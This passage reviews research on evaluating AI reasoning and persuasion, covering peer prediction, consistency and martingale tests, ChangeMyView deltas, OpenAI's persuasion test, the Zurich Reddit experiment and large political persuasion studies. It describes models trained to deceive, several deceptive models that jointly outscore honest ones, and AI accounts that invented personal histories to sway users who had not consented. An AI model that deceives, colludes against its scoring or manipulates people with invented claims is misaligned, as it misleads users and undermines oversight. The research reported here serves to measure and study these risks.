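If reading A raises the predictor's probability for B from 2% to 6%, A scores ln 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 1%, A scores −0.69. The method adds up these scores over every pair of models. The idea is that a student who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes, while one who got it wrong can't reconstruct the right solution.

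Under assumptions like those of the truth serum, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for models with different background beliefs, if there are enough models and predictors and they all come from the same population. But a dishonest equilibrium can score equally well. If every model swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would predict one another just as well once the predictor had adjusted.

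In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model's judgments as the reward. However, the same training had little effect on a model that had not been trained to deceive.

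A weak predictor may even be better than a strong one. It has to rely on what it reads because it can't work out the answer by itself, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions more and gets a lower score. Peer prediction usually separated honest from deceptive answers better when the predictor was smaller relative to the models it scored. The same pattern appeared with the model that Wen and colleagues trained to argue convincingly, whose deceptive answers came from reward training rather than instructions to lie.

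All the questions had known answers, which the researchers used only to check the scores. The table shows how closely average peer prediction scores tracked average accuracy.

| Subject | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

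This is discouraging for questions without checkable answers, because the humanities are probably the closest of these subjects to philosophy and policy, and the score barely predicted accuracy there. Qiu and colleagues suspect that background beliefs differ less in science.

The results for individual answers are also weak. The best predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge. The correlation was negative for the two largest predictors. Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label do tend to be low, as Qiu and colleagues point out, but that can't explain a negative correlation. Scores with a bell-shaped distribution that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would also still have a correlation of about 0.8 with correctness.

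On a question with no known answer, peer prediction could expose a model that hides or distorts what the others report. It can fail when many models distort in the same way. In one test with four models, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better. Using a much smaller predictor reduced this problem, although results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The same problem can arise without coordination if models learn the same mistaken argument from similar training data, because repeating it would help predict the others' answers and so earn a reward.

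### Consistency and ACCoRD

Another approach is to compare a model's answers with each other. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), a test by Cooper and colleagues that forms part of their Conceptual Reasoning Index, asks models for probabilities and preference orderings on conceptual questions and checks whether they fit together. For example, one copy of a model gives the probability of a claim A, and another copy gives the probability that A and B are both true. The answers must satisfy

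P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

because A is true whenever both claims are.

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that there are objective moral truths, and a 40% chance that there are objective moral truths and utilitarianism is among them. Nobody knows the correct probabilities, but these can't both be reasonable. If the model treated them as fair prices for bets that pay £1, it would buy a bet on both claims for 40p and sell a bet on the first for 30p. It would then lose money in every case, 10p if both bets or neither paid out and £1.10 if only the first claim were true.

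Language models wrote nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, and an automated process screened them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, about 4% of the total, and the index uses only these. The hand check matters because a badly written constraint could penalise a model for a reasonable difference, such as one between two senses of "free will". A score of 100 means perfect consistency, and in August 2026 even the best models scored well below that.

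Two contradictory answers can't both be true, so a set of answers must be consistent to be entirely right. Contradictions are therefore a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning on a topic, even though they don't show which answer is wrong. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Ten unrelated yes-or-no claims allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete sets of answers, all of them consistent, and at most one is entirely correct. A fanatic who deduces everything from one false principle can also be more consistent than a sensible person who is still making up her mind.

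For the same reason, a model could get a high score without reasoning well. It could adopt an arbitrary set of opinions and derive every other answer from them. Training on consistency alone might reward this, because revising one opinion risks contradicting many others. It is safer to use ACCoRD to disqualify models than as a training reward.

### The martingale test of opinion change

Opinion change also has a consistency requirement. If you were sure that reading an article tomorrow would make you more confident that a policy works, you would already have a reason to be more confident today. For a rational person, the average of the beliefs she might hold later must therefore equal her present belief:

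E[later belief | present belief = p] = p

Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Someone who is 60% confident might think the article is equally likely to leave her at 80% or at 40%, so she expects to change her mind, but not in a particular direction.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this to test language models. They measure a model's belief at the start and end of a stretch of reasoning on many questions, and fit a straight line:

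change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and it should be close to zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means the model tends to become more confident in what it already thought likely and less confident in what it thought unlikely. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

An invented example with five questions shows the calculation.

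| Initial belief | Final belief | Change | Initial belief minus average (0.50) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.015 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | +0.01 | −0.10 | −0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 | +0.30 | 0.015 |

The average change is zero, so the slope is the sum of the products (0.028) divided by the sum of the squared differences in the fourth column (0.20), which gives 0.14. The intercept β₀ is −0.07. The line predicts that a belief of 0.80 will rise by about 0.04 and a belief of 0.20 will fall by the same amount. A real test would need many more questions to rule out chance.

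He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasts, decisions about academic papers, and opinions from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their views. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.103 for opinions and 0.037 for forecasts, so the models were more entrenched on opinions, which are harder to check. Instructing the models to think critically made little difference overall.

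The forecasts had known outcomes, so the researchers could check their accuracy. Set-ups with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores (the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0). A positive slope could simply mean that a model started out too cautious and became more confident as it reasoned, but in that case its forecasts should improve. The link with worse forecasts makes this explanation less likely. However, He and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't show a similar link for the paper decisions, and the forum's opinions have no answer key.

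How belief was measured is another weak point. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated how confident they sounded. Its estimates correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated 20 or fewer problems. These correlations don't rule out a systematic distortion. If GPT-4o gave more extreme scores to longer arguments, the slope would be positive even for a model whose confidence never changed.

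The slope also misses some predictable changes in confidence. A model that becomes 10 percentage points more confident in every claim it considers violates the martingale equation, but its slope is zero because the change doesn't depend on the starting confidence. The change appears only in the intercept, so anyone using the test to look for one-sided persuasion should check both numbers.

A model that never changes its opinion can pass, because every change is zero and so is the slope. A model that changes its opinion at random could also pass. If developers rewarded low scores, they would need a separate check that the model still responds to good evidence.

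Researchers could in principle apply the same test to human readers, including debate judges, whose prior beliefs may influence their verdicts. But the test needs many unrelated questions. If a hundred residents with different views about a proposed roundabout all learned that the site was too narrow, their confidence that it would work should fall almost to zero, with the biggest falls among its strongest supporters. The slope would be close to −1, even though every resident had responded sensibly to the same fact.

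## Changed views on the ChangeMyView forum

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people publicly report that someone has changed their mind. A member posts a view with at least 500 characters of reasoning and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a "delta" (Δ) and explains how and why. A program confirms each delta and keeps a leaderboard of the members who have earned the most. The forum opened in January 2013 and had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023).

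Researchers study deltas because, as *Changing Views* (2019) points out, an observer can't tell which argument persuaded someone unless that person says so. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) adds that several people usually try to change the same poster's mind, so researchers can compare a reply that worked with one that failed. Moderators also enforce rules against low-effort replies. These features make it easy to treat a delta as the mark of a good argument. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026), for instance, presents predicting deltas as a way to assess argument quality.

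### Which replies win deltas

Tan and colleagues collected about 20,000 discussions from 2013 to 2015. Although the posters had asked for counterarguments, about 70% of the busier discussions ended without a delta. For each successful argument, the researchers found the unsuccessful one in the same discussion whose opening reply used the most similar vocabulary, leaving out common words such as "the":

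similarity = (distinct words in both replies) / (distinct words in either reply)

If two replies contain 60 and 50 distinct words and share 22 of them, they have 88 distinct words between them, and their similarity is 22/88 = 0.25. Replies matched this way are more likely to raise similar points, so more of the difference in their success probably comes from how the writers phrased those points.

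In one pair, the poster wanted to let people drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. One challenger listed three problems, including who decides what counts as reckless and how courts would assign blame after a crash. The other wrote a longer reply describing how quickly a driver doing 65 mph catches up with one doing 40. The longer reply won the delta, though an expert might well prefer the shorter one for raising more independent objections.

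Successful replies tended to be longer, use calmer language, and contain more links and more hedges such as "it could be the case". The strongest predictor of success was how much a reply's content words differed from those in the original post, which may mean that the reply raised new considerations. The table shows how often simple statistical models picked the successful reply from 807 pairs that the researchers had held back for testing.

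| Information used | Opening reply | Opening replies cut to equal length | Challenger's whole side of the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Word overlap with the original post | 65% | 64% | 71% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so these cues are useful but weak. The result doesn't show that posters ignore reasoning, because the matching was meant to reduce differences in content. Links still predicted success after the replies were cut to equal length, which is a mild sign that posters respond to evidence.

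Timing had a large effect too. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth, and entering early also helped newcomers to the forum. Posting later doesn't in itself make an argument worse, but latecomers may have repeated points that the poster had already conceded, or the poster may have stopped reading.

### What a delta records

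A delta shows that one person thought a reply changed something about their view, but not how much. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an abstract by researchers at the University of Zurich, reproduces a discussion in which the poster wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. One challenger replied that this would breed resentment between physics and English teachers. The poster gave the reply a delta and thanked the challenger for raising factors the poster had ignored, but didn't say they had dropped the proposal. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) note in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* that the label doesn't distinguish partial concessions from complete reversals.

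The absence of a delta is even harder to interpret, since the poster may never have read the reply. Tan and colleagues reduced this problem by using only discussions in which at least three arguments had failed before the poster's last comment. Each delta also comes from a single reader, so inter-rater agreement can't be calculated. Unlike a before-and-after experiment, the forum has no control group to show whether the poster would have changed their mind anyway.

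The posters are an unusual audience because they choose to have their views challenged, and the forum asks them to accept that they may be wrong. Chen, Chen and Li add that Reddit users are probably younger and more politically engaged than most people. An argument that wins a delta here might not persuade someone who didn't ask to hear it.

The most serious limitation is that nobody checks whether the new view is better. As with other measures of opinion change, a reply that talks a poster out of a true belief counts the same as one that corrects a mistake. The explanation that comes with a delta helps a little, because it shows what persuaded the poster and readers can check that if it is factual, but a count of deltas omits the explanations.

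### OpenAI's persuasion test

OpenAI used the forum as material for a test of how persuasive its models were. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Collect posts from the forum, along with persuasive replies by its members.
2. Prompt a model to write its own replies.
3. Show human evaluators a post with either a human reply or a model's, and ask them to rate how persuasive the reply is from 1 to 5, using a rubric.
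4. Collect 3,000 ratings and calculate how likely a random model reply is to get a higher rating than a random human one.

OpenAI reported this probability as a percentile. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*, GPT-3.5 (2022) ranked in the 38th percentile, o1-mini in the 77th and o1 in the high 80s. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* put o3-mini between the 80th and 90th. OpenAI used the phrase "clear superhuman performance" only for scores above the 95th percentile, which none of these models reached. All of them are now several generations old.

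A model can reach a high percentile without writing very persuasive replies. If every human reply got a 2 and every model reply got a 3, the model would be in the 100th percentile with middling ratings. It is also puzzling that the system cards describe the models' arguments as "similarly persuasive" to human ones, since a model that only matched human replies would be around the 50th percentile, not the 80th to 90th.

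More importantly, the test measured agreement rather than opinion change, although its posts came from ChangeMyView. The original posters never saw the models' replies, and the evaluators didn't necessarily hold the views the replies argued against. One of OpenAI's example posts argued that guests should take their shoes off by default. An evaluator with no opinion about shoes can say whether a reply sounds persuasive, but that is a form of approval.

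OpenAI used the scores to help set each model's persuasion risk level, which was "medium" for both o1 and o3-mini. Persuasion was one of four risk categories tracked in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion, so the test was no longer used to set a risk level. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks for further research.

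### The University of Zurich experiment

The Zurich researchers did put AI replies in front of real posters, but without telling them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their accounts commented on 1,061 posts, which the researchers had assigned at random to three conditions. *Can AI Change Your View?* gives these results for the 478 posts that remained after excluding the ones that were later deleted:

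| Condition | How the models wrote the reply | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | From the post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalization | From the post and the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their posting history | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community aligned | After training on comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
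| Human baseline | Not applicable | 3% | 2–3% |

For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose among them in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content.

The exclusions removed more than half the posts, and if posters who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. But if the three groups were about the same size, the AI replies received roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, that would be about 7% of all 1,061 posts, still more than double the human rate.

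Speed could also have helped, since Tan and colleagues found that early replies had an advantage, but the Zurich researchers report that their results held when they controlled for reply speed. The human baseline is easy to beat because it averages over everyone who replied, including people who put in little effort. However, the personalized replies also did better than about 98% of the forum's most successful regular members.

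Personalization made no clear difference. The model trained on past winning comments succeeded about half as often as the models in the other two conditions, which is surprising if winning comments share a style that a model can learn. The training may not fully explain the gap, because the trained model was a version of GPT-4o, while the other conditions also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a large Llama model.

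The posters had not consented to take part. The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment, and the researchers planned to tell the community only after the experiment ended. The forum's moderators made it public in April 2025 and complained to the university, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish the study, so others cannot check these figures against a full paper.

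The moderators also reported that some of the accounts had invented personal histories, such as being a sexual assault survivor or a trauma counsellor. These inventions affect what the deltas show, as well as raising ethical problems. Chen, Chen and Li found in older data from the forum that replies did better when they combined an appeal to the writer's experience or to expert authority with other kinds of argument. A poster who gives weight to a survivor's account may be reasoning sensibly, but if the account is false, the poster has awarded the delta on the basis of a lie.

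### Language models as simulated posters

Asking a language model to play the poster would avoid deceiving anyone and would take little enough compute to use in training. Chen, Chen and Li tested whether simulated posters react as the real ones did. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from the data that Tan's group had collected. In each pair, one reply had won a delta and the other hadn't. Eight models, each playing the poster, read each reply separately and decided whether it had changed "their" view.

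The models disagreed with the real posters in 41% to 46% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half of the replies had won a delta, kappa here is simply

κ = 1 − 2 × error rate

so an error rate of 41.1% gives 0.178. A perfect match would score 1.

The results also depended heavily on the wording of the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of replies when it played the poster. When it was asked to predict, as an outside observer, whether the same replies had changed the poster's view, it predicted a change for only about 20%. All eight models counted fewer replies as persuasive in the observer role, though the size of the drop varied. A developer could therefore make an answer look far more or less persuasive by changing the simulated reader's instructions.

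The models also responded to different features than real posters did. Real posters tended to reward replies whose vocabulary differed from that of the original post, while the models preferred replies with similar vocabulary. The models also gave more weight to signs of credibility and probably less to emotion, although there were too few purely emotional replies to draw a firm conclusion. Training a model to persuade simulated posters could teach it to echo the user's wording and mention credentials, whether or not this persuades people.

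Using a panel of models would not solve the problem. The models agreed with one another more than with the posters (kappas of 0.19 to 0.55), so they seem to share errors that averaging would not remove.

Labruna and colleagues gave models the easier task of picking the winner in each of the 807 test pairs. Models shown both replies together tended to pick the second, so the researchers had them score each reply separately. Given only the reply, five models were right 54–57% of the time. Adding the original post raised this to 59–62%. The best result, 64.5%, came from having OpenAI's o3 score each reply for six persuasion strategies, such as distraction and attacks on reputation, and training a small network on the scores. Tan and colleagues had reached about the same accuracy for opening replies a decade earlier by counting words.

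Some of this failure may come from the deltas themselves. A reply can win or lose because of when the poster read it or what they already knew, which no reader could predict from the text. Labruna and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recognised winning arguments about as well as people did. If so, human strangers are also poor judges of what would change a poster's mind, which is a further reason to doubt that the ratings in OpenAI's test measure this.

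## Before-and-after experiments on political opinion

In a before-and-after experiment, people state how far they agree with a policy, talk to someone who argues for it, and then state their view again. These experiments record changes in a person's own opinion, whereas OpenAI's persuasion test asked evaluators how persuasive a reply seemed. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that making people view a message more favourably does not necessarily change their attitudes.

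Political questions suit this kind of experiment because, although they have no checkable answers, arguments about them contain many checkable claims. Researchers can therefore measure opinion change and the accuracy of those claims in the same conversations.

### How the design works

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, followed these steps with adults in the UK:

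1. **Rating before.** Participants rate their agreement with three statements about an issue from 0 to 100, and the researchers average the ratings. This lets them allow for where each person started. If ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, for example, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance in the second, which helps about as much as nearly tripling the number of participants.
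2. **Random assignment.** A computer decides who talks to which model and who talks to none. This rules out the possibility that open-minded people chose the persuasive conversation.
3. **Conversation.** The model argues for a position fixed in advance, for 2 to 10 turns. It can't improve its result by picking the easier side.
4. **Rating after.** Participants rate the same three statements again.
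5. **Control group.** Some participants have no persuasive conversation, which shows how far opinions would have drifted anyway.
6. **Follow-up.** The researchers ask some participants again a month later, which shows whether the change outlasted the session.

If the control group doesn't talk to anyone, the experiment can't rule out that any friendly conversation would have made people more agreeable. A later study by some of the same researchers addressed this by having the control group chat with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

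Dropouts can still distort the result. If a chatbot annoys some people so much that they leave, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group would have. Hackenburg and colleagues lost about 2–4% of participants after assignment, and there was some evidence that the losses differed between conditions. Their main findings held when they assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

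### What made models more persuasive

The study used 19 language models and 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. The preprint reports 76,977 participants. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports more than 42,000, so the higher figure may count some people more than once.

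A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by roughly 10 points compared with the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than the message did. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interaction in two American studies. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the earlier work they contradict as smaller in scale, so it may have missed a difference of this size. After a month, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

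Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points to the shift in opinion, or 1.8 among models that the researchers had given identical conversational training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimated that even a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.2 points.

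They also tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made no significant difference. The second method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict opinion change. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the open models' average of 7.3. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models from the large companies gained much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

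Tailoring the argument to the participant added only 0.4 points, even when the model was given their age, party and reasons for their opinion. On ChangeMyView, personalised replies likewise received about as many deltas as generic ones.

The wording of the model's instructions mattered more. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, changed opinions by 8.3 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the basic instruction, including appeals to the participant's moral values and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the other person's views at length.

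Hackenburg and colleagues explain much of this with *information density*, the number of checkable claims the model makes in a conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight sets to compare, the interval around it runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all the experimental conditions, information density accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion. These figures don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because instructions to use evidence may also change a model's tone or how confident it sounds.

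### Persuasion and accuracy

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. This threshold is lenient because a claim that is barely more right than wrong would pass.

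The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

| Change to the model | Opinion change (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
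| Instruction to invent information (Llama, 405 billion parameters) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The instruction to use facts similarly reduced accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received it, 62% of the model's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Because GPT-4.5's accuracy under the same instruction differed by 16 percentage points between experiments, the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

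Inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making more claims. The last row of the table supports this, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The number of false claims also did not predict opinion change once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has used up its best evidence may fill the rest of a fact-heavy conversation with weaker or invented material.

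The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points. They contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives about 15.5 accurate and 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive group, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 in the average conversation, or over three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

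These figures rest on a language model's judgement. Two professional fact-checkers scored the claims in 198 messages, and their average scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. But all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show that the scoring model was equally good with claims from newer models. The correlation also wouldn't reveal whether it consistently scored claims too high or too low.

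### Persuading voters in either direction

Experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025 applied the same design to elections. Participants in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. Simon reports that these conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and that the AI again persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence. According to a summary by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, the effect shrank when researchers told the AI to avoid factual claims.

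The title of AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) states the most important result for this subject. If one chatbot moves voters towards a candidate and another moves similar voters towards the opponent, opinion change can't show which candidate is better. Opinion change in the Levers experiments likewise can't show which policies are better.

### Debaters against a slowed-down AI

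Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with unusually persuasive people. Their four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The first three measured opinions on ten UK policies. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best, and the other human persuaders argued the same positions.

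| Persuaders | Preparation | Opinion change (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

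The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also had money at stake, including a £1,000 prize for the best persuader. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their past conversations had moved opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant.

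The researchers then made the AI reply more slowly and briefly. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. The constrained version waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words, close to what the debaters had done in the first experiment. With these constraints, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points.

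This suggests that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can say in the time available. Under the constraint, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in opinion change.

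However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of information, because the constraint changed both message length and speed. A long reply that arrives instantly also gives the reader less time to think of objections. The interface widened the speed gap because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply.

The claim counts also fit the explanation less well than the tie suggests. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of roughly 4.6. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims but only tied with the debaters. If each proportional increase in claims had added as much persuasion as it did between the constrained and unconstrained AI, the constrained AI should have won by about 3.6 points. The debaters therefore seem to have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing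 better ones. One of the study's regressions weakly supports this. It estimates that people are 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI that makes the same number of claims, although the confidence interval just includes zero. Quantity of information probably explains much of the AI's lead over people, but not everything that makes someone persuasive.

The participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change and with the feeling of having learned a lot. This is only indirect evidence against the idea that true claims were more persuasive in these conversations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to hear true or false claims. Some models made a larger share of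 accurate claims than the human persuaders did, and others made a far smaller share, so an AI doesn't have to be inaccurate to persuade.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, at least when little money was at stake.

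Most of the change in opinion faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lasting change of 1.9 points is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But using the scores from the day of the conversation to measure people's settled opinions would have overstated the AI's effect nearly sevenfold.

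### Automated tests that rank models differently

Experiments with thousands of people are expensive, so developers often test persuasion with a language model playing the person to be persuaded. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) ran nine published tests of this kind on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model being tested tried to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In others, it played a con artist asking for money, steered a conversation so that its partner would say a secret codeword, or rewrote a text to make it more persuasive.

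Seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.25. With fifteen models, a model's position therefore typically differs by about five places from one test to another, compared with about six if the rankings were unrelated. This slight agreement came mainly from the smallest models, which ranked near the bottom on most tests. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero.

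Refusals account for part of the disagreement. The researchers scored a refusal as zero persuasion, so a model that declined to act as a con artist looked like a bad persuader. Leaving out refusals raised the average correlation to 0.34. Some models also refuse indirectly. When asked to argue for a false answer to a factual question, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood in 64% of its attempts. When it argued for the false answer, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect good safety training rather than weak persuasive ability, and developers can't tell which unless they report refusals separately.

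The kind of task seems to matter too. Model rankings from the five tests that called for open argument correlated with one another at 0.56, while rankings from the three that called for manipulation barely correlated (0.03). Dementaviciute and colleagues treat this pattern as only suggestive because there were just eight tests to compare. Most of the open-argument tests also ranked models in much the same order as general benchmarks of knowledge and instruction-following, so some of their agreement may reflect general ability rather than persuasion in particular.

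These problems limit what a developer can conclude from an automated score, but they don't undermine the experiments with human participants, which didn't use simulated readers. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues that simulations of this kind can't reliably model people's beliefs, and the fact that simulated posters didn't match real ones on ChangeMyView supports that view. Even if the simulated readers were realistic, a model's rank would depend heavily on the task it was given.

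### Outside the laboratory

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but doubts that this will make as much difference elsewhere as some people claim. One early prediction about AI and elections, quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't panic yet*, foresaw a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Simon thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Participants in these experiments agreed to discuss politics and were paid for it, while most voters would not choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a chatbot about tax policy.

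In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) similarly expect that most people will go on reading little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. A rough calculation shows why reach matters. If a campaign got 5% of the electorate to have one conversation each, with the same effects as in the expert study, average opinion would move by about 0.65 points on the day and 0.1 points several months later.

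Cost is less of an obstacle. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48–75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. But PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* reports that the same researchers think traditional methods still work better on a large scale, although this could change. They also note that their participants knew they were talking to an AI as part of a study, which may have made it seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would.

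There are good replies to this scepticism. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the 2026 study that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The companies behind these chatbots already have their users' attention. People also return to the same chatbot, and no one yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep an effect from fading. Finally, campaigns in close elections care about shifts of a fraction of a point.

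There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory, where the University of Zurich's accounts changed the views of ChangeMyView posters who didn't know they were in an experiment. But those posters had asked for counterarguments, so the result doesn't resolve Simon's point about attention. The absence of visible effects on elections is weak evidence either way, since a shift of a tenth of a point would be nearly impossible to detect in an election result. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run both large studies, also describes the real-world effects as uncertain.

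### What a fact-check adds

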